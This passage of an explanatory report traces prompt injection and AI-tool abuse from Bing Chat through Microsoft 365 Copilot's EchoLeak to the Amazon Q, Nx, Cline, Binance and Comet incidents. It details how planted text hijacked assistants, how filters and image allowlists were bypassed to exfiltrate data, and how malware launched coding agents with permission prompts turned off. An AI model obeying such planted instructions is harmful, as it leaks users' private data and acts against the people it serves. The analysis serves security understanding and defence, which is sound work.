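The answer depends on what counts as wide deployment. On 1 March 2023 Willison linked to a demonstration in which a web page turned Microsoft's Bing Chat against the person using it, so a connected assistant was already available to the public by then. That was ten months after Preamble's email and less than six months after the flaw was named. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March, at first for a "small set" of users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). Less than eight weeks later, in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Willison recorded the first attack on a plugin that he had seen in the wild, an instruction added to the end of a video's transcript.

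The time between the warning and wide deployment was much longer if wide deployment means an agent that operates a browser for ordinary customers. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, three years after Willison's first post. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that the launch post had mostly left his biggest question, how OpenAI was dealing with prompt injection, to an earlier document. Stuckey, the company's head of information security, then discussed prompt injection explicitly in a long post.

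Even the shortest of these intervals gave developers time to decide what a model should be allowed to access. More time might not have led to a fix, since three years of further work had not produced one when David C wrote for Britain's cyber security centre in December 2025. OpenAI knew about the problem when it launched plugins, because it named the problem in its announcement.

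## From Bing Chat to Microsoft 365 Copilot: planted text takes over an assistant

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that could search the web and read the page a user had open. Microsoft later sold companies Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads their email, files and internal messages. Researchers took control of both with planted text. The two cases are about two years apart and differ mainly in how much the assistant could access.

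### Commands from someone outside the conversation

Riley Goodside typed his commands to GPT-3 himself in 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023; originally titled *More than you've asked for*) named indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts commands in text the model will read, and described two ways to carry it out. The attacker can plant commands in a web page, a social media post or a code library and wait for a model to retrieve them, or deliver them, for instance by emailing someone whose assistant reads the mail.

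Text on the web had already changed Bing Chat's behavior by accident. A user had published a critical post about the chatbot. When the user asked Bing Chat to look them up, it read the post, and its replies to them were hostile from then on. Greshake and colleagues asked what someone could achieve by planting such text on purpose.

They sorted the possible harms into six classes:

- gathering information, such as a user's name or passwords
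- fraud, in which the assistant passes on a scam
- intrusion, in which the attacker keeps control of the assistant or uses its tools
- malware, including planted text that spreads itself
- manipulated content, such as false summaries
- loss of availability, in which the assistant stops working properly

The list covers much more than stolen data, and some of these harms need only a chatbot that reads a hostile page.

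### What they showed and what they argued

In the first version of the paper, Greshake and colleagues mostly attacked an assistant they had built themselves. They used text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, and gave it tools to search, open web addresses, read an address book and send email. Each tool returned material the researchers had prepared, and none accessed a real system.

In one test, a user asked when Albert Einstein was born. The assistant retrieved an encyclopedia page with an instruction, hidden in a comment, to search for a particular keyword instead. That search returned a longer set of commands, which the assistant obeyed by answering in the voice of a pirate. The hidden comment made up 34 of the input's 1,865 tokens, or 1.8 percent, so an attacker did not need to fill the page with commands.

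Other tests covered the more alarming classes of attack. The assistant saved planted commands to its memory and followed them again after a reset. It fetched new orders from an attacker's server each time the user spoke to it. It also read an email containing instructions to forward the same message to everyone in the address book, and did so. That email resembles the "cognitive virus" that Yampolskiy mentioned in one sentence in 2015, though it reached only three imaginary contacts.

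The model often strayed from the attacker's aim, and the researchers had trouble getting it to keep fetching instructions over several exchanges. They also changed the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a commercial tool that suggests code, by planting a comment in another file. The effect was much weaker in larger programs.

The tests on Bing Chat are better evidence because Microsoft had built and released it. Greshake used a demonstration page to show that a website could hide commands from visitors in text of font size zero. If a visitor had allowed Bing Chat to read open pages, the hidden text turned it into a "Social Engineer" that tried to get the visitor's personal information and pass it to the attacker. The visitor only had to chat while the page was open, not ask about it. Microsoft responded by stopping Bing Chat from reading pages hosted on GitHub's web service, where the demonstration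 was, but an attacker could use another host.

Greshake and colleagues also made Bing Chat deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. When they told it to avoid the New York Times as a source, it searched for evidence to justify this without being asked. In one session, it cited an article about the newspaper losing its verification mark on Twitter as proof that the paper had lost credibility. Other planted commands gave it so much background work that it often failed to answer. One attack still worked when they wrote it in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

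The researchers did not measure success rates, but they reported that their commands often worked on the first attempt, even when they contained spelling mistakes. They used only web pages stored on their own computers, to avoid harming other users. They argued that the attacks would also work through pages found by a search engine, which was plausible, but they did not show it. They listed automated defamation among the threats but gave no example.

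They expected larger models to follow planted commands better, because such models follow all commands better. They also expected attackers to target AI personal assistants by email, but they could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot because they had no access to it.

### The steps in between

Getting data out was the hard part of the early attacks, but many chat programs made it easy by displaying images in the model's answers. To show an image, the user's browser requests it from a web address. A hijacked model can put the user's private information in that address, as in the ping attack on Claude Code, and the browser will send it to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

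Johann Rehberger, who had combined ChatGPT plugins to expose a user's email, found that Bing Chat had this flaw. According to *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he reported it on 8 April 2023 and Microsoft fixed it on 15 June. As far as he could tell, the fix let Bing Chat load images only from a few Bing addresses.

In February 2024 Rehberger moved on to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an email that made the assistant search the user's mailbox for a login code, so the attacker could now choose which private data entered the conversation. The image route was closed, so he hid the data in a link as invisible characters. The theft was fully automatic except that the user had to click the link. His paper *Trust No AI* (2024) records that Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

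### EchoLeak: from an email to the attacker's server

Aim Security, a startup that sold protection for AI systems, found a way to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. Adir Gruss, its chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that his team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked internally. By January 2025 they had a working attack, which they named EchoLeak.

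When an employee asks Copilot a question, retrieval software searches the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history that the employee can see, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's input. An attacker therefore needs an email that the search will select. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team wrote one long email covering several ordinary office subjects and repeated the commands under each, so questions on various topics brought it up.

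Microsoft had a filter meant to catch such emails before the model read them. The team got past it by addressing the commands to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Office emails often contain instructions to colleagues, so this kind of text is hard for any filter to recognise.

The email contained instructions for Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address. Unlike the bookkeeper's assistant, Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack had to get the data out through its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers but missed some less common ways of writing them.

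This first version of the attack required the employee to click a link. The team next used an image, as Rehberger had with Bing Chat. The Copilot page loaded images only from a list of approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's own, so the team looked for an approved service that would fetch content from other addresses. One belonged to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, and worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker. Another belonged to Microsoft Teams and required no action from the employee. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker.

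The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the commands had come from. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim does not have to open or click anything. In the technical accounts, this attack still depends on the employee using Copilot. Reddy and Gujral assume an employee who uses it at least occasionally, and Ravia writes that the email enters the model's input when the employee asks a question. Gruss described the risk more broadly, telling Goldman that Copilot scans email in the background, which might suggest that even an idle assistant would leak. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's input at the time: the chat history, documents retrieved for the question, and names loaded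 in advance. That could be very damaging, but it would not expose everything the company has stored.

Both Aim and later writers called EchoLeak a first, but whether that holds depends on how the claim is worded. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used for "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". But Rehberger's Bing Chat flaw was also in a released product, and he describes it as zero-click. Ravia argues, more defensibly, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile source or tightly limited what could be stolen, and that EchoLeak did neither.

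### The score, the repair and the search for victims

EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft and the database's analysts agreed that the attack could be carried out over a network, with low complexity, no account and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the attack could also reach beyond the faulty component and alter some data, while the database's analysts judged that it could do neither.

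The repair took five months, which Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Gruss said the repair took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new type of flaw to them. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its findings on 11 June.

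Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before it affected any customers, and Aim knew of no victims. On 14 June, three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded exploitation as "none", though it also judged that attackers could automate the attack. A later entry would probably have added little, since the attack no longer worked.

### The lethal trifecta

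In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published five days after Aim's announcement, Simon Willison (2025) named the pattern behind EchoLeak and many similar attacks. He warned against combining the three permissions that exposed the bookkeeper's payroll: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Bing Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot both had all three.

| | Bing Chat, spring 2023 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2025 |
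|---|---|---|
| Private data | The conversation, including anything the user could be coaxed into typing | Email, stored files, internal websites and staff chats |
| Untrusted content | A web page the user had open | An email from anyone |
| Way out | An image loaded from the attacker's address | An image loaded through Microsoft Teams |
| The user's part | Chatting while the page was open | Asking an ordinary question |

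The method for getting data out hardly changed in two years, except that EchoLeak had to route it through an approved service. The assistant's access to private data changed much more. Bing Chat had little information about its users, so Greshake's hidden text had to make the chatbot ask for it. Copilot already had access to the company's records, so the attacker didn't need to trick anyone into revealing anything. The attacker could also choose the victim by emailing a particular person, such as a finance director, instead of waiting for people to visit a hostile web page.

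The Copilot leak also shows that the trifecta can be hard to spot. A company checking Copilot's permissions would have found that it could not send email, but the data leaked because a browser displayed Copilot's answer. Willison warns that data can get out in almost limitless ways, and gives the example of a connector for GitHub, the code-sharing site, that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes where the strangers could see them.

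Willison listed 14 earlier products with the same weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator in February 2025. Companies had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Of the three elements, this is the easiest to remove, because an office assistant that cannot read the company's files or its incoming mail is of little use. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings, though this also deprives it of useful information.

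Microsoft has blocked the ways data can leak out one at a time, but this has not been enough. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that could take emails, security codes and files through Copilot after one click on a link. The link contained the planted text, which Copilot received as if the user had typed it. Phishing filters were unlikely to stop the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address, The Next Web reported.

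Ravia's team, by then part of Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click attacks in December 2026, together called ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes how data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The code ran in a sandbox that was supposed to block outgoing traffic but failed to. Microsoft had fixed all three by mid-November. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes the team's conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products and so has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, but Microsoft did have to repair the same assistant repeatedly.

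Gruss, like CAISI, blamed the flaw on such assistants mixing trusted instructions with outside data. Ravia proposed a narrower rule, that an email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use the company's internal information. Ravia compared the flaw to a program without privileges getting a privileged program to act for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

The trifecta is a test for data theft and does not cover every hijacking. Greshake and colleagues needed only untrusted content to make Bing Chat lie about Einstein. An agent that can delete files or make payments could do serious damage without sending any private data out. Removing one of the three conditions therefore protects a company's private data, but not necessarily its users or its money.

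### How much a demonstration proves

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and neither they nor Microsoft reported any customer who lost data to EchoLeak or ReLeak. Press coverage can make this unclear. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims, but ReLeak was Cato's own research. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent through a connected Gmail account, was also a demonstration, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

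A sceptic can fairly ask why criminals had not used this method if it was so easy. Even Willison (2025) took this question seriously, wondering in a December post on *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. Attacks on companies' own AI tools have since had victims, but those cases don't show that anyone would have used EchoLeak.

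EchoLeak proves that an outsider with only an employee's email address could get past all of Microsoft's defences and extract private data from a widely used product. One success is enough to show that the defences were inadequate. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, and Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default settings had left most organisations exposed. EchoLeak is also much stronger evidence than Yudkowsky's secret AI-box games, because Aim gave Microsoft the details and Microsoft confirmed and repaired the flaw.

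We can learn little from a demonstration about how often an attack would succeed or how many people would try it. Neither Greshake's team nor Aim published a success rate, and a severity score describes what could happen, not how likely it is. The effort required also affects how many people would try. Barely polished commands from Greshake's team worked on Bing Chat, while EchoLeak took a specialist team about three months. Microsoft's defences had made the attack harder, and a thief who can trick an employee into giving up a password may not bother with it.

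The absence of known victims is not strong evidence of safety either. EchoLeak hid its source and sent the data through Microsoft's own service, so a victim would have had little to notice. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers and might never have appeared in the customer's security records. Microsoft could look for signs of an attack more easily than its customers could, but it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it knew that nobody had been affected.

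Rehberger answers the sceptic with "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when an organisation ignores a safety rule and gets away with it. Each success makes the next risk look more acceptable, until something goes badly wrong, as some have argued happened with the space shuttle Challenger. This explains why companies might keep connecting assistants to private data despite the warnings. It is not evidence that a disaster is coming, because an organisation that was right to relax a rule would also have had no accidents.

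Greshake and colleagues had argued more directly in 2023 that their attacks were practical with existing technology and that attackers had an incentive to use them, though they thought "futuristic risks" such as power-seeking AI were still worth evaluating. EchoLeak showed they were right about the technology, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they had been unable to test. The incentive needs little proof, because thieves want company secrets. A demonstration of an escape would also have to show that the model formed the aim by itself. When the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, people had set it that task, so even a success would have shown only that the model was able to do it.

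## Attacks through companies' own AI tools, 2025 to 2026

The attacks on Bing Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot were demonstrations by researchers. From July 2025, real attackers also began using AI tools that their victims had already installed. Four cases have enough public documentation to examine. One attack failed, and another ended in the theft of about $6.3 billion.

An AI tool can play a part in an attack without making much difference to it, just as a burglar may use a ladder he finds in the garden to reach a window he could have climbed to anyway. For each case, it helps to ask whether the attack would have worked without the tool. The answer can depend on whether we mean the route the attacker took, which may have needed the tool, or any available route to the same result.

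| Incident | The victim's AI tool | How the attacker got at it | Was the tool necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A coding assistant | Through code added to its official release | No, and the attack failed anyway |
| Nx, August 2025 | Coding agents on programmers' computers | Through malware that started them as the user would | No, though it may have found extra files |
| Cline, February 2026 | An agent that sorted bug reports | Through planted text, according to security companies | Yes for that route, but similar thefts have happened without AI |
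| Binance, October 2026 | An internal tool | Through an engineer's infected computer | It was part of the route; whether the attackers had another is unknown |

The first three are supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a program at its source and its users then install the tampered version. Programmers make good targets because they install a lot of software and their computers often hold credentials for other systems.

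### Amazon Q: an order to delete everything

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. Amazon keeps the code for this extension on GitHub, where outsiders can read it and propose changes. In July 2025 an attacker added code to the extension, and Amazon's automated release process sent it to users in version 1.84.0.

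The attacker did this with an access token, a digital key that lets its holder make changes, according to a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025). But the attacker told 404 Media, which broke the story, that a brand-new account had submitted a proposed change and received administrative permissions in return, CyberInsider reported. The security researcher Michael Bargury searched GitHub's event logs for the proposal and found no trace of it. The two versions may still be compatible, since a proposed change can itself be used to steal a token, as the Nx attackers showed a month later.

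JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code would have started the command-line version of Amazon Q and given it written instructions to wipe the computer and delete the user's cloud resources. The attacker left the model to work out the commands.

AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped it from running, so the model never received the order and nothing changed on customers' systems. AWS has the most to lose if this is wrong, and outsiders would have trouble checking it because Amazon removed all traces of version 1.84.0 from GitHub. But anyone whose computer had been wiped would have noticed and probably come forward.

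The tampered version was available for six days. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the tampering to 13 July and the release to 17 July. Amazon began investigating on 23 July, after security researchers reported a problem, and released a clean version the next day, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Amazon also revoked and replaced the credentials. CyberInsider criticises the company for making no public statement until 404 Media had published its report.

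The attacker could already add code to the extension, and a few lines of ordinary programming would have deleted users' files more reliably than asking Amazon Q's model, which might have refused or made mistakes. But the model might have adapted its commands to the cloud accounts it found on each computer, and an instruction in plain English might have got past a scanner looking for destructive code. Because of the syntax error, neither possibility was tested.

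The attacker's motive may better explain why they used the AI assistant. BeyondMachines reports that they wanted to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", and using the assistant made that point more vividly than a plain script would have. The more serious fault was an ordinary security failure, though, because a stranger had got code into an official Amazon release and could have put anything in it.

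### Nx: malware that asked the victim's agent for help

Nx, a tool for building large software projects, had about 4 million downloads a week, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). Programmers get it from npm, a public registry of software packages, where anyone with the project's npm token can publish a new version.

The attackers stole that token through an automated job on GitHub. BeyondMachines reports that a flaw was introduced into the job on 21 August 2025, and that the attackers exploited it by submitting a proposed change with a specially written title. Google's open-source security team, in a note reproduced by GCVE (2025), also attributes the theft to a GitHub job that allowed code injection. In such attacks, the software runs part of a stranger's text as a command. As with SQL injection, no language model is involved, and programmers know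 how to fix the flaw.

The attackers then published eight poisoned versions of Nx and poisoned versions of some of its plugins. An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. The attackers' script searched the computer for credentials and posted them to GitHub in a new repository under the victim's account, according to the Nx advisory reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025).

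The script also checked whether the programmer had any of three AI coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line tool or Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with an option that turns off requests for permission, and told it to look for sensitive files. The option lets programmers leave an agent to work without approving every step, and the script could use it because it ran with the programmer's own rights.

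StepSecurity, a company that protects automated software jobs, called this the first known case of malware using programmers' AI command-line tools. The Amazon Q attacker had tried much the same thing a month earlier, so the claim is true only of malware that actually ran.

Accounts differ on how much of the searching the agents did. BeyondMachines describes the AI tools scanning the computer for sensitive files, and CyberInsider says the malware exploited them to get data out. But the Nx advisory describes the malicious code itself scanning files, collecting credentials and posting them. A cloud security firm quoted by The Hacker News (2025) also found that the malware searched for sensitive files, extracted credentials and used the AI tools.

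If the advisory is right, the attack did not depend on AI, because it would still have stolen credentials from a computer without an AI agent. The agents may have helped by finding files that a fixed list of names and locations would miss. The security firm Socket noticed that the prompt in the main Nx package differed from the one in the plugins, which suggests the attackers were still experimenting.

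The attack leaked more than 1,000 working GitHub tokens, dozens of credentials for cloud services and npm, and about 20,000 files, according to the security blog hackernoobtips. The blog is a minor source, and its figures cover everything the malware leaked, so they don't show how much the agents contributed. The evidence that the stolen tokens worked is stronger. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that in a second wave on 28 August, which also needed no AI, attackers used the tokens to log in to victims' GitHub accounts and make private repositories public.

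Just before midnight on 26 August, the Nx team revoked every npm token that could publish its packages. It published an advisory two hours later. It then discovered that Nx Console, its extension for Visual Studio Code, had been installing the poisoned versions automatically, so some people may have been infected without choosing to update anything. By the following afternoon the team had released a corrected extension, required two-factor authentication for all its packages and restricted the automated jobs that outside contributors could start. On 27 August GitHub disabled the malicious repositories it knew about, but by then anyone could have copied their contents.

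These measures closed the route the attackers had used to get in. None of them concerned the AI agents, and they would have stopped the attack whether or not the victims had agents installed.

### Cline: a bug report that reached the release system

Cline is an AI coding agent. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line program. The new version included an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email that same month. Nothing else in the package had changed, according to GitLab's advisory *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026).

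The attackers got in through an AI agent that Cline's developers used to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who had helped raise the alarm about the second wave of the Nx attack, found that this agent was vulnerable to prompt injection, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

According to the security company Rescana, the attacker first manipulated the triage agent, which Rescana identifies as Claude, into running code inside Cline's automated system on GitHub. That code tampered with the cache, where automated jobs store files so that they do not have to fetch or build them again. The job that published Cline's nightly releases had higher privileges than the triage agent, and Rescana says the attacker was able to steal the publishing token when that job ran.

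Khan clarified that he was not responsible, writing in an update to his research that he "did NOT conduct overt testing on Cline's repository" (quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*). Cline's advisory establishes that the attacker had a stolen token, but the link from that token to the triage agent comes from the security companies. If they are right, this is the only one of the four cases in which a stranger's text, read by a model during its work, is known to have started a real attack.

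It is also the case where the AI tool mattered most. Without the triage agent, a malicious bug report would have waited for a maintainer, who would probably have deleted it on finding instructions to run strange code. The agent gave someone with no access a way to run code inside Cline's release system.

The theft still needed two ordinary weaknesses. A job that handled strangers' text could affect a job that published software, and the publishing token was long-lived, so a thief could keep using it until somebody revoked it. If the two jobs had been properly separated, the attacker would have gained little by hijacking the triage agent. Someone who checked the agent on its own for the lethal trifecta might have found no access to important secrets, because the token belonged to a different job.

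Six months earlier, the Nx attackers had stolen the same kind of token by putting hostile text in a title, with no AI to read it, so this sort of theft does not require an AI agent. But the Nx flaw was a programming mistake that the team could correct, whereas an agent that reads bug reports stays exposed to hostile ones as long as prompt injection has no reliable fix.

The confirmed damage was slight. The tampered version was available for about eight hours, and installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that the advisory calls "non-malicious". Cline's code editor extensions were not affected, according to OSV (2026). The company released a corrected version and revoked the token, according to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* on Cline's blog, and told users to remove OpenClaw if they had not meant to install it.

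Cline's users were lucky that the attacker chose to install OpenClaw. The same script could have searched their computers for credentials, as the Nx script had. Installing OpenClaw still carried some risk, because it gave people an agent that could act on its own without their having asked for one.

### Binance: a record theft with an AI tool in the middle

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. Binance published its first full account on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises that account in detail. Most of the attack Binance describes was conventional hacking.

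The campaign began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets that hold and send Binance's cryptocurrency clicked on a malicious search ad and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers. The engineer had wanted to install a popular AI coding tool, according to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. Binance detected the malware, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

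In September they approached a second engineer through a real job site, posing as a company that was hiring. A supposed recruiter held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photographs and videos to build trust. Near the end of the next interview, the attackers told the engineer to download a test assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise. The malware replaced part of a legitimate programming tool and let the attackers send commands to the computer.

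On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of the engineer from June and a third engineer. On the June engineer's computer they found a token that let them deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen token to deploy their own container and ran the script that started the theft. They received 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets within four minutes.

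Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments. The attackers had instead got into part of Binance's own system and submitted withdrawals through it. That system was what Hardy called a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, though it was conventional software rather than AI.

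### What happened to the AI tool

Binance's report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. According to the published chronology, the attackers reached an internal AI tool from the second engineer's computer and used it to compromise two other computers. Press accounts have made this sound more dramatic. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* refers to the attackers using Binance's own AI models to carry out the attack.

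That could describe at least three things. The attackers might have planted instructions that the tool followed when the other two engineers used it, which would be prompt injection. They might have used the second engineer's account to give the tool orders directly, if it had access to colleagues' computers. Or they might have exploited the tool as ordinary software, for example by changing a file it distributed to its users, in which case the language model may have played no part.

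The second explanation seems most likely, because the attackers already controlled the computer of someone who could use the tool. It also fits Binance's response, which was to rebuild the tool and its access controls, though a company would probably have done the same after either of the other kinds of attack. The safest description, based on the evidence Binance has released, is that attackers abused an AI tool through an employee's compromised computer. Nothing published shows that they planted text for a model to read.

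The AI tool gave the attackers a way to get from the second engineer's computer to the wallet team's, but hackers were moving between computers inside company networks long before language models existed. In June these attackers had infected an earlier computer belonging to one of the two engineers without using the tool, though Binance noticed and replaced it. Binance had also stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. The attackers were persistent enough that they might well have found another way in, but they might also have been caught while looking for it. There is not enough published information to tell which would have happened.

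Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told the Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the AI on the victim's side, not any AI the attackers may have had. He listed the other elements, including the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and said "none of it required a model".

Segal is right about those steps. Security experts and officials have warned about fake job interviews for years, as Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX said in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The attackers may still have used their own AI, perhaps to write the malware or invent the recruiter. Segal's argument shows only that they didn't need to. He also called the Binance attack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's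 AI tools. That is true if size is measured in money, but the Nx attack had raised the same question 14 months earlier.

Segal recommended that people run unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards, and claimed that this "removes the entire attack". It would have protected the second engineer from the test assignment, but the attackers would still have known whom to target on the wallet team and would presumably have tried something else. His suggestion that companies promise in advance not to punish engineers who report a suspicious job assignment may be more useful, because reporting one means admitting to job-hunting on a work laptop. He stressed that he did not know whether fear of admitting this had delayed anything at Binance.

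The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied responsibility. The withdrawals went on for nearly four hours. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, slightly less than Binance first estimated. Binance said it would cover all the losses. It also replaced the affected computers, cancelled the engineers' credentials and tokens, and rebuilt the wallet system. It would be wrong to attribute the full $6.3 billion to hijacked AI, because the AI tool was involved in only one of the theft's many steps.

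### When the order seems to come from the user

Hackers often use programs already on a victim's computer, such as network administration tools. Security specialists call this "living off the land", and it saves the attacker from bringing in software that might set off an alarm. Amazon Q and the agents in the Nx attack served much the same purpose, except that the attackers could give them instructions in English.

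These attacks differed from those on Bing Chat and Copilot, where the attacker had to get the model to treat a stranger's text as an instruction. The Nx script started the agent just as the programmer would have, so the agent received the script's order as a request from its user. A model that could perfectly distinguish its user's words from everyone else's would therefore have been no safer.

Other defences could still have helped. A model could refuse to wipe a computer or hunt for passwords no matter who asks, though programmers sometimes have good reasons for similar requests. An agent's developers could also make it harder for other programs to turn off its requests for permission, but this is difficult on a computer where malware can already do whatever the user can. Coding agents usually run on developers' laptops. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Infosecurity Magazine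 that these are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of developers' work.

How much an AI tool adds to an attack seems to depend on what the attacker could do without it. The Nx script already had the programmer's permissions, and the agents it started had no more than that, so they could add little beyond a cleverer search. The person who attacked Cline could at first only file a bug report, but the triage agent let them run code. The Binance attackers had one engineer's computer, and the internal tool somehow got them into two more.

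If that is right, a coding agent confined to one programmer's files is a less valuable target than an agent that accepts text from the public or has access to many employees' computers. Companies have been adding agents of the second kind, and sometimes relaxing their rules to do so. Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that the exchange had loosened some permissions during its push to adopt AI that year and would now restrict staff to the information they needed for their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). The remark concerned employees' access to sensitive information and does not establish that the looser permissions let the attackers in. Binance has invited three outside security firms to audit its defences.

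## Browser agents: how often hijacking succeeds and what reduces it

A browser agent is an AI model that uses a web browser on someone's behalf. It reads pages, clicks links, fills in forms and moves between tabs, often while the user is logged in to email, shops and work accounts. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers built around such an agent. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that adds an agent to Google's browser.

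Browser agents meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta almost by definition. Cline's triage agent read whatever people filed as bug reports, but a browser agent may read anything on the web, and it can act in every account the user has open. Since August 2025, Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on its browser agent, which are some of the best evidence on how often hijacking works and what reduces it.

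### A comment on Reddit

In July 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, looked at Comet while planning their own agent. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that used a Reddit comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. A user triggered the attack by opening the page and asking Comet to summarise it.

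Comet passed part of the page to its model without marking which words came from the user and which from the page. The agent followed the hidden instructions, and the user did nothing beyond asking for the summary. It opened the user's Perplexity account page, copied the email address there, and started a login that made Perplexity email a one-time code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

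Browsers have long kept websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops code on a Reddit page from reading a Gmail page in another tab. Chaikin and Sahib point out that the rule gave no protection here because the agent opened Gmail with the user's own privileges. The attacker didn't need to control a website either, since anyone can comment on Reddit.

Perplexity released an initial fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the vulnerability appeared to be fixed. Brave published its account a week later, then tested again and found that Perplexity still had not fully addressed this kind of attack. Several other research groups reported flaws in Comet between August and October, according to PPC Land.

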